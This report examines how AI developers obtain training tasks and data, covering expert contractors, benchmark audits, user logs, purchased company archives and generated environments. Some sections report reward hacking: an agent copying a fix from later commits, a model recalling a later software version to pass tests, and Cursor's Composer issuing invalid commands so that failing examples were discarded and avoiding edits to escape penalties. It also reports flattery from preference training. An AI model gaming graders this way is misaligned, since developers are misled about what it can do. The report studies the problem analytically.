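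Pay varies too much between professions for one answer to cover them all. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed-matter physicists (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 or more for specialised professionals, and some workers reportedly make $1,000 an hour (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). Copywriting work at Mercor started at $45, and tagging Instagram videos paid $21.

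High rates are weak evidence of scarcity, because a lawyer who can earn several hundred dollars an hour from clients will expect something similar from an AI company. Pay cuts are better evidence of whether workers are scarce. In November 2025 Mercor ended the tagging project, on which about 5,000 people worked, and invited them to do the same job at a lower rate of $16 an hour. Thousands accepted. One writer of prompts and rubrics lost $8 an hour when she moved to a nearly identical project with harder requirements. A company that was short of such workers could hardly cut their pay like this. No comparable cuts have been reported for radiologists or physicists. A weak job market has also helped the recruiters. On Handshake, a job site for graduates that also sells training data, postings in August 2025 were down more than 16% from a year earlier, and applications per posting were up 26%.

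Experts are scarce when a task must be intellectually hard enough that a very strong model fails it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, needed a fourth tier after OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 20% of the existing questions in spring 2025. Scientific American reported that only a small group of people in the world could write questions at that level. The required level also keeps rising. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An engineer who could write a useful task at the start of those eight months may have been unable to by the end.

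But models also fail at tasks that don't require rare talent. They can answer advanced physics questions and still recommend changing trains where the lines don't connect. Alex Ratner, who runs the data company Snorkel AI, told The Verge that models struggle with ordinary work whose intermediate steps have no clear measure of success. Finding those failures takes patience and a good knowledge of what current models can do, which a leading accountant may well lack.

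### Why checking is harder than hiring

A founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" compared with managing them and controlling the quality of their work. Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard was limiting the company's revenue. A neolab researcher found it hard to hire anyone who could oversee the work. Several interviewees said the ideal task author has both knowledge of a field and long experience of prompting models, and one thought the best candidates were people who had already written widely used benchmarks.

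Founders benefit from this view, since quality control is much of what they sell. It is also in tension with another founder's remark that the main advantage of large data companies is that "they have the guys" and can staff a project faster than a developer could. Access to experts is worth paying for when a developer is in a hurry, but that doesn't show that experts are hard to find given a little more time. Evidence that doesn't come from sellers also shows that sound graders are hard to write.

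### Reward hacking

An agent can cheat on the calendar bug task if the repository's history still contains the fix. The history is a series of saved changes, called commits. Unless the engineer who makes the task deletes the later commits, the agent can find the one that repairs leap years and copy it. Every test then passes, and the agent gets the same score as if it had worked out the repair from the error. A neolab researcher gave Barber and Denain this example of reward hacking, and said that resisting such tricks is the minimum for an environment.

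Suppose one of four rollouts copies the fix from the history, while the other three attempt the task honestly and fail. Training then makes the model more likely to search the history and less likely to repeat any sensible debugging steps from the failed attempts. Searching the history doesn't help in real work, where the fix doesn't exist yet, so the developer has paid for a task and computing that trained the wrong behavior. According to Barber and Denain, models have become less prone to exploiting graders over the past year, but interviewees still ranked the problem first.

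A grader can also fail correct work. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the programmers' own fix to a code-checking tool added a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, but the tests import it, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes. In another task, the description covers one of three faults in a mathematical function, but the tests check all three. If every rollout fails such a task, the developer has wasted computing power. If one rollout happens to guess the name, training rewards the guess and penalises correct solutions.

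Some faulty tasks have a low pass rate that is above zero, which is what developers look for in a hard task, and these tend to stay in use. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are faulty, and retires the 80% of sound tasks that the model masters. That leaves 180 sound tasks. If all the faulty ones remain, their share of the set rises from 10% to 36%. Training on the remaining hard tasks can therefore mean training increasingly on mistakes.

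### Errors in carefully made tasks

Nobody outside the industry can inspect private training tasks, but three audits in 2026 measured errors in public benchmarks that experts had built or checked with unusual care.

SWE-bench Verified was created because many tasks in its predecessor were faulty. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering the 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify in 35.5% of the 138, and checked for features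 it didn't mention in 18.8%. The other 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken.

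Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version changed 135 problems and removed 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Faulty tasks found | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
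| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 screened, 286 reviewed closely | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 corrected or removed | 42% |

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. About 16% of all 500 problems have known faults. The true figure is probably higher, because a test that accepts wrong solutions produces no failures and so would not have drawn the auditors' attention.

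SWE-bench Pro does contain tests of that kind. Engineers judged inadequate tests to be the most common fault in 9.4% of its tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 34% are broken, only 66% are sound, so the model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may come from lenient tests and others from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible problems in SWE-bench Verified. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a later version of the software, including the name of a parameter that the tests required.

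It is hard to say how far these rates apply to private training sets, where faults could be rarer or more common. OpenAI says many of the coding faults arose because programmers wrote the descriptions and tests for colleagues who knew the discussion around them. Experts can avoid this when they write tasks specifically for training. Developers also see thousands of rollouts on their own tasks and can drop tasks that give odd results. But the benchmarks had years of public attention, and their makers could afford checks that no one would pay for on an ordinary task. Auditing a $200 task the way SWE-bench Verified was audited would cost $600 if six engineers each spent an hour on it at $100 an hour. Rubrics for office work raise a further problem, because two competent accountants may disagree about what deserves credit without either being wrong.

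The audits show that qualified people miss many faults, even when three of them check the same work. They also suggest that models are becoming useful checkers. OpenAI says agents now find flaws that were previously too costly to look for, though in its own comparison the agents found fewer than the engineers did.

### Deadlines, AI use and turnover

Suppliers organise the work in ways that make it harder to check. Nearly every Mercor worker interviewed for *You Could Be Next* said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. Managers dismissed people who could not keep up. A retail expert who wrote questions about inventory dashboards to stump AI models saw her target time per task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they could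 not answer, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

All the data companies forbid contractors from using chatbots to write their work, and they record contractors' screens and keystrokes partly to catch it. A task written with a chatbot's help may still be good, since it can pass a blind solve and trial rollouts. Chatbot-written rubrics are more worrying. In a rubric for an accounting task, for example, the criteria may repeat what models have already learned about good accounting and omit what the developer was paying an accountant to add.

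The time pressure also makes the supplier's records inaccurate. One worker turned off the clock while reading instructions and kept working unpaid whenever he went over the target, so his manager would have concluded that the target was realistic. Workers also complained of contradictory instructions from managers in their twenties who didn't know the field, and they usually didn't know which company the data was for or what it was meant to teach. Researchers say they want task authors who have a sense of how people use a product, but that is hard for workers to provide without this information.

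Few people stay long enough to get good at the work. Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to the excerpt of her essay in Longreads. Mercor told her that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. The instability comes partly from the customers. About half a dozen developers buy most of this data, and each needs a given kind of task only until its model has learned from it, so a project with thousands of workers can end overnight. These accounts can't show how common the worst treatment is, because people with grievances are more likely to talk to journalists. But writers, lawyers and designers tell similar stories, so one bad manager is unlikely to be the explanation.

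### The breach at Mercor

Relying on a few suppliers also carries a security risk. Mercor confirmed that attackers reached it in spring 2026 through a compromised update to LiteLLM, an open-source software package (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, 2026). One lawsuit alleges that the breach happened on 27 March and exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud (The Next Web, 2026). By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, which claim that the stolen material included interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers (PYMNTS, *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*). Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

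The breach gave customers reason to worry too, because custom datasets reveal what a developer is trying to teach its models and how. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused all work with Mercor indefinitely and that other developers reviewed theirs. Zhidongxi reports that Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor by late July.

The breach does not seem to have reduced the overall supply of experts. Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier, and Meta could presumably buy elsewhere, as other developers did when they left Scale AI. But a customer that changes supplier loses the experts who had learned its standards, and the new supplier has to train and check a new group.

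### Would fewer, better-made environments help?

Mechanize's Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that the industry should replace contractors' piecework with the work of full-time specialists. They say low-paid piecework was enough to teach early chatbots the basics, but models now fail at long projects such as running large software systems. In their view, designing training for those projects takes months of continuous attention, which even a highly skilled contractor can't give in scattered hours. For example, an infrastructure engineer has to keep systems secure and running when parts of them fail, and testing whether a configuration works once measures little of that ability. They want the specialists to build rich software environments, which they expect to stay useful as models improve, much as a good game suits players of different levels.

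Mechanize sells environments, and its post ends with an advertisement for software engineers. The post doesn't compare tasks from full-time staff with tasks from contractors. The evidence on turnover and rushed work supports its criticism of the present system. The audits give less support to its proposed remedy, because experienced engineers and research mathematicians had vetted the faulty tasks, so skill is not enough without repeated, adversarial checking.

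Fewer errors would justify only a limited rise in price. If contractors' tasks are priced at $1,000 each, 30% of them are faulty, and each task uses $2,400 of computing (Mechanize's own estimate), then each sound task costs about $4,860. If full-time staff made no errors, the developer would break even at a price of about $2,460 per task. Their tasks would be worth more than that only if they improved the model in ways that contractors' tasks cannot, or if faulty tasks did lasting damage to the model as well as wasting computing. Both are plausible for long projects, where a grader has to judge months of decisions, but neither has been measured in public.

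The stronger objection to relying on permanent staff is that they can't include an expert in everything from tax law to woodworking. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, and research on tool-using agents suggests that a model's performance levels off when it is trained on the same few applications. A small full-time team could build the environments and graders and bring in outside experts for the content, keeping the same experts from one project to the next. This would address much of Besiroglu and colleagues' criticism, but the team would still have to check every task those experts wrote.

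## Can records of real work and product use supply the missing data?

Hired experts have trouble inventing realistic work. According to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, told WIRED that AI developers were unhappy with simulated tasks because these missed the disorder of a real company. Mercor now sells real companies' records, so Foody has a commercial interest in this complaint. But it suggests the obvious alternative of training on work that people have already done.

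Developers can draw on logs of people using AI products, files and messages that companies accumulate in ordinary business, and recordings of people at work made specifically for training. All of these are far more plentiful than tasks written by experts, but they rarely include everything needed for SFT or RL.

### What the records leave out

The accountant's task from the previous section, in which a ledger and a bank statement differ by $4,310, could also come up at a real company. The finance director emails an accountant to ask why the accounts don't match. Two days later the accountant replies "sorted" and attaches a corrected ledger. The company's archive now contains the request and the result, but no record of how the accountant found the duplicate invoice, perhaps during a phone call, or of whether the correction was right.

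A screen recording of an accountant's work would show every file she opened, but not why she opened it. If she had asked an AI assistant for help, the log would contain her request, the assistant's actions and her reaction, though her reaction might only be a question about something else.

| Source | Usually contains | Usually lacks | Use in SFT | Use in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product logs | The request, the model's actions and the user's reaction | The user's reasons, and what happened to the result later | Sessions that ended well, or the user's corrected version | The reaction serves as the reward, or the request becomes a new task |
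| Company archives | Messages, documents and finished results | The steps in between, the reasoning and a judgement of the result | Someone has to reconstruct the steps | The request becomes the instruction, and someone writes a grader |
| Work recorded for training | Every action in order | The reasoning, unless the worker explains it, and often the goal | A demonstration, once someone has checked it | The result helps someone write a grader |

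To turn the email exchange into an RL task, an engineer first restores the ledger and the other files to their state before the director's email, which becomes the instruction. The engineer also has to remove every later message. Otherwise the model can open the attachment and copy the corrected ledger, just as the coding agent copied the leap-year fix from later commits. Then an accountant checks the original correction and writes a grader that also accepts other sound corrections. The accountant doesn't have to invent a company, because the archive provides one, but still has to do the checking, which is the harder part, as discussed in the previous section.

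### How Cursor learns from accepted suggestions

The code editor Cursor is the best-documented case of learning from product use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports that the model handled over 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor turned programmers' responses to its suggestions into a reward.

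In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore earns the most reward by making suggestions only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

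GRPO compares several attempts at one task, but a programmer sees one suggestion and moves on, so Cursor can't collect 63 more reactions to the same moment. It relies instead on a large volume of single reactions. A suggestion of 20 tokens, say, also takes far less computing than an agent's rollout of 500,000.

The training method requires user responses to the current version of the model, because data from an older version shows how well that version's choices worked. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day. Deploying a version and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 million to 33 million requests, though only some led to a visible suggestion.

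The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users worked at the same pace, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Rejections fell much more, by about 30% if users had accepted 30% of suggestions before. The improvement came mostly from holding back bad suggestions, which makes the editor less distracting but is weak evidence that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

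### Applying the method to agents

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests the new version on benchmarks before releasing it.

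In a comparison with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are small for such a large amount of data, although Cursor can repeat the process several times a day. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that training needs large batches to make progress. The signal is noisy because a programmer may keep a faulty edit without noticing the fault, or delete a good one when the plan changes.

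Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a misspelled instruction to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

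Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. That is true of broken commands, but users may not object to behavior they enjoy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributes the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to RL on user preferences.

Live data records how real users behave, which simulations can't easily match. A developer can copy a code repository almost perfectly but can only guess at how a simulated user should act. Product logs include vague requests and ones that change halfway through. Barber and Denain note that companies like Cursor can also build training tasks from user data. A programmer's request, the code at the time and the change they finally kept would supply most of a task, though someone would still need to write tests.

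Patel and AJ consider user behavior the most important dataset, and think it could let start-ups train their own models without a large budget for synthetic data. Cursor is no longer such a start-up, because SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* shows how sensitive user logs become when the company that holds them is sold, though an investigation does not prove that any confidential data was misused.

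### Which conversations can developers train on?

For most products, the obstacles to collecting logs are mainly legal and commercial rather than technical. Until 2025 Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' conversations, and it normally deleted them within 30 days. It then asked users to decide by 28 September 2025 whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. According to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if users don't opt out. The company said the data would improve its detection of harmful content and its models' coding, analysis and reasoning.

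The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on those plans. Programmers with individual subscriptions could therefore supply long agent sessions, which are more useful than ordinary chat for the tasks now in demand. The policy did not apply to Claude for Work, the government and education products, or the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software.

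OpenAI similarly used consumers' ChatGPT conversations for training in 2025 unless users opted out, but excluded business customers' data by default. The excluded data is probably some of the most valuable for training agents, since businesses use models for the office work that public datasets lack.

Neither company publishes how much of its usage is open to training, so any estimate rests on assumptions. Suppose that business and API customers account for 50% to 80% of a developer's usage, and that consumers who opt out account for 20% to 50% of consumer usage. The developer could then train on the rest, which is between 10% (0.2 × 0.5) and 40% (0.5 × 0.8) of all usage. The share may also vary widely by task. For example, the developer might have access to much hobby programming but almost none of an accounting firm's tax advice.

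A dispute about Anthropic's most capable models shows how strongly businesses guard this data. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses from Mythos and Fable for 30 days to detect cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic promised not to use them for training or anything else unrelated to safety. Customers still objected. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular with businesses used to zero retention, where the developer stores none of their data.

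Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August and that Anthropic has listed its data retention policy as a business risk. Anthropic's share-sale filing discusses the problem, and thezvi includes it among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

In September Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until it could introduce a new system (TechRadar, *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*). It released an early version of that system in November. Customers still keep the 30 days of data, but on their own cloud services and with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of attacks, but the company's staff can't read it. OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts and responses from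 OpenAI itself, even while the model processes them.

Keeping data for safety is different from training on it, but a developer can't train on data it can't access. If businesses won't let Anthropic keep their data for a month to stop cyberattacks, they are unlikely to let it train on the same data without a large payment or some other benefit.

A business can still use its own data to train a model, for example by supplying examples and a grader to OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service. This helps with that company's work but leaves the developer's general model unchanged. Patel and AJ observe that models fine-tuned for individual companies have generally lost out to the next general model.

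### Buying companies' archives

Developers have found it easier to get work records from companies that no longer have customers to lose. The American low-cost carrier Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026 and sold its internal records to pay creditors. Mercor bid $7.5 million, and Google won the August auction with $10 million, according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*. The data broker Micro1 later offered $12.5 million. Google accepted stricter privacy terms after the flight attendants' union objected and more than 120 members of Congress raised concerns. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale to Google on 17 November, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*.

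Most accounts put the archive at about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 30 million lines of code. Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026) instead gives 1.9 billion emails from 91,000 accounts. Copies may explain the difference, since one email to 500 employees sits in 500 mailboxes. Message counts therefore overstate how much distinct work an archive contains.

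The price looks low compared with the cost of expert-written tasks. For $10 million, Google could have bought 5,000 of those tasks at $2,000 each, or 50,000 at $200. If one email in 10,000 started work that could become a task, 100 million emails would yield 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, before the cost of removing personal information, restoring old files and writing graders. All the tasks would also come from one airline and the software it used, and a model's performance tends to level off when it trains on the same few applications.

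To get more variety, a developer needs records from many companies. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on company data and says it pays between $100,000 and $2 million for a medium-sized business's records. At an average of $500,000, Micro1 could buy records from 2,000 companies. If each company's records yielded 200 good tasks, there would be 400,000 tasks, close to the number that a $1 billion RL run could use in five passes. The records alone would then cost $2,500 per task, more than a finished task usually costs. Micro1 can spread that cost by licensing the same records to several developers, but those developers would then train on the same material.

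Micro1 uses company data in three ways. It can clean the records and license them to a developer. It can freeze them at a certain date and supply them as a simulation in which a model takes over work already in progress, which solves the problem of restoring old files. It can also place an unfinished AI agent in the company and collect feedback on its work, which creates new product logs that developers usually can't get under ordinary business contracts.

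Some businesses have sold their records. VanHack, a recruitment company, sold Micro1 its Slack conversations, customer database and Google files, and a marketing agency sold design files and checklists. In *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026), Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, says about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale, although small ones rarely have enough data to qualify. SpaceX has informally discussed buying the records of failing start-ups to train Grok, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

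It is harder to tell how much developers buy. Strangers offered Steven Levy, a WIRED journalist, $350,000 to $1.8 million for his company's records, and one of them claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were paying media companies such sums. Anthropic told WIRED that it doesn't buy the workflows of active businesses like the magazine. But according to Inc. Russia, Micro1 plans to resell data to developers including Anthropic. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's denial covers only some kinds of business or only direct purchases.

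Estimates of the market's size also conflict. Ansari puts current spending on data at $40 billion to $50 billion a year, including spending by robotics companies and other businesses. WIRED couldn't verify this figure. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI data to reach only about $6.5 billion in 2027. Ansari is trying to persuade companies to sell to him, so his figure deserves less weight.

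### Recording people at work and working with software makers

By recording employees, a developer can capture the order in which people do things, which archives lack. In 2026 Meta installed software on its employees' laptops to capture keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* reports that Meta's technology chief told staff they couldn't opt out, and that more than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and exempted a small group.

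Meta suspended the programme in June after the recordings became visible across the company. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance records, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. Meta says participation will be optional if recording resumes. A voluntary programme would collect less data, but the data might be better because employees who agree can explain what they are trying to do and why. Mandatory recording mostly produces logs of clicks without those explanations.

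Professionals can also sell work they have already finished. Handshake confirmed to WIRED that it offered a freelance journalist $1,000 for one article. The company licenses professional documents so that developers can test how models handle knowledge work, and much of this business involves graduate students' work. These documents show what a good result looks like, which helps in writing a grader, but they contain few of the steps that led to it. The missing steps matter for SFT because longer traces of agents' work seem to make better demonstrations.

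Software makers may be able to provide better environments without handing over anyone's files. A company such as Salesforce knows how its product behaves and where users make mistakes, so it could supply an accurate test version instead of the buggy imitations that researchers complain about. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and both Shopify and Stripe. The details aren't public, but they think it likely that the software companies often help create environments or tasks. Other companies resist, including Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its website and sued Perplexity over an agent that shops for users.

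### Privacy and ownership

The employees who wrote the messages rarely have a say in the sale or receive any of the money. Scripps News' *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* reports that the union originally complained that Spirit's sale agreement didn't require anyone to screen for confidential employee information. Google replied that it wasn't seeking personal information, and that an independent company would remove it before Google received the records.

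Under the revised terms, the sale excludes medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen jointly with the union, must review the cleaned data, and Google may not try to identify anyone in it (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

Removing names may not make records anonymous. If a message mentions a colleague's upcoming knee surgery and a roster shows that one flight attendant in that city missed the following three weeks, anyone who can connect the two can probably identify the person, even if both records replace the name with a number. The union pointed out that the original agreement required links between datasets to remain intact, according to My Big Plunge's *Google Is Buying Spirit Airlines’ Data for $10 Million to Train AI*. But a developer needs those links to build a realistic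 scheduling task, because the emails have to match the roster. Better privacy can therefore make the data less useful. Google's agreement seems to allow for this, since Infobae reports that Google can withdraw if cleaning removes more than 8% of the data.

Data sellers promise different levels of protection. Foody says Mercor has personal data removed before it receives any records, and that others can verify the removal. Ansari admits that anonymisation isn't foolproof.

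A company may also possess data that it has no right to sell. Mondaq's *Selling Company Data For AI Training*, a legal guide, notes that emails and chats often contain other companies' confidential information. In the Spirit case, a software supplier claimed to own the records its platform had generated. Slack's terms prohibit outside app providers from training large language models on data from its API. Companies also have to honour the privacy promises they made when they collected the data, and most of those promises don't mention AI training.

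Nick Heiner, who works on training environments at Surge, said someone offered him a large company's codebase for millions of dollars, and he concluded that the sellers had no right to it. Careful buyers will reject such offers, which leaves them less usable data than brokers list. In Europe, public posts also carry legal risk. Ireland's data regulator has been investigating since April 2025 whether X lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok.

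### Could agents learn mostly from their own experience?

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will eventually need much less human data. They expect agents to act over long periods, observe the consequences and learn from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam score, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. They expect the data from this experience to far exceed the stock of human data. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more using proof-checking software.

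The prediction is easy to accept in terms of volume. Cursor collects billions of tokens every five hours, and every rollout in RL is already an agent's own experience. It is less clear whether experience can also provide the new tasks and reliable grading that are in short supply. AlphaProof had software that could check any proof quickly and at little risk, but checking most other work is slower and riskier.

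Feedback on real work can take a long time, which limits how often a developer can update a model. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, the 350 training steps in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiment would take 73 days. If each step had to wait a week for results, they would take almost seven years. Running thousands of tasks at once makes each update more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait. A developer could keep training on older data while waiting, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this makes training more difficult and increases the risk of over-optimising. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

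A measurable result can still be a poor indicator of how well an agent did its work. If sales rise after an agent plans a marketing campaign, the cause may be the plan, the season or a competitor's mistake. Averaging over thousands of campaigns would separate these causes, but few companies run that many. The measure may also not reflect what people want. A tutoring agent rewarded for exam scores has an incentive to teach only what is on the exam. People would still have to choose good measures and watch for reward hacking, as Cursor's engineers did.

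Live systems also limit how much an agent can safely experiment. Much of the value of RL comes from hard tasks that the model usually fails, and developers accept tasks with pass rates as low as 2%. No customer would keep using an agent that failed 98% of the time. Cursor can learn from live use because a bad suggestion wastes about a second of a programmer's time, while a bad change to an airline's schedule could strand passengers. Developers also can't reset a live system to compare many attempts from the same starting point. An airline can't rerun the same morning to test 63 other schedules. Product use is therefore best suited to improving what a model already does fairly well.

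Silver and Sutton's argument is much stronger for simulations, where agents can fail safely, start again and get results within minutes. AlphaProof learned in such a setting. But a simulated airline needs realistic schedules, staff, customers and rules for judging the outcome, and a person or a program has to build all of this before agents can gain experience in it.

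## Can software and models make the training tasks themselves?

If software could build a simulated airline and grade what agents do in it, the supply of tasks would grow with computing power instead of with the number of people willing to write them. Developers already automate much of this work for puzzles and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Models can also invent office tasks and build simple applications for them, but the graders they write are harder to trust.

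### Programs that generate endless problems

A short program can produce any number of sorting problems. It picks random numbers, inserts them into a fixed instruction, and sorts them itself to get the answer. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 hand-written environments of this kind. Each has an instruction template, a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty, and a program that checks answers. The problems come from programming contests, calculus, optimisation, classic algorithms and logic puzzles.

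The model has to work out each answer in text, without running code. A language model isn't needed to sort numbers, but Zeng and colleagues expect the practice to teach more general skills, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking results and backtracking when an approach fails.

Difficulty adapts separately in each environment. Training starts at level 0. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest level so far and gotten 90% of them right, the system adds a harder level, such as one with longer lists to sort. It also drops the lowest level when the range gets too wide. At a 90% pass rate, most groups of 16 rollouts still include both successes and failures, so the model can keep learning until the problems get harder.

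Zeng and colleagues compared this method with fixed ranges of difficulty. When they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters only on sorting problems from levels 0 and 1, it eventually mastered them all and stopped learning. A range from 0 to 100 lasted longer, but few of the problems suited the model at any one time, so it learned less. Choosing a good range in advance would be difficult with many environments. After 400 steps of training on 256 of them together, the highest level reached in each varied from 0 to 12.

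### A test on a model that had stopped improving

The experiment most relevant to data scarcity started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it by RL on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, until its performance levelled off. Zeng and colleagues trained it further, either on the same problems or on their 400 environments, and compared the results on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic.

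| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain | Gain per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ProRL problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points | 0.14 points |
| The 400 environments | about 1,100 | 3.37 points | 3.1 points |

The model could evidently still learn, so the old problems were at least part of the reason it plateaued. The size of the difference is less certain, because another team ran the continued training on the old problems, and differences in its settings may explain some of the gap. The new problems also were of different kinds and had adaptive difficulty, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

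In a separate experiment that isolates the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 others. Every model did better with more environments. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems of one kind, so the improvement must have come from having more kinds of problem.

In another test, on a model that had not yet had RL for reasoning, training on the 400 environments gave results about 2 points better than training on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Zeng and colleagues call their approach far cheaper, but they don't put a price on their labour, so the costs are hard to compare. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepMath-103K cost about $392,000 if the $138,000 doesn't already include the computing. With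 labour at $100 an hour, the 400 environments would cost less only if they took under ten hours each on average.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve, so a simple program can grade answers it couldn't find itself. For example, a program can make a Sudoku by filling in a complete grid and hiding some of the numbers. Solving the puzzle may take a long search, but to check a solution, the program only has to confirm that it keeps the visible numbers and that every row, column and box contains each digit once.

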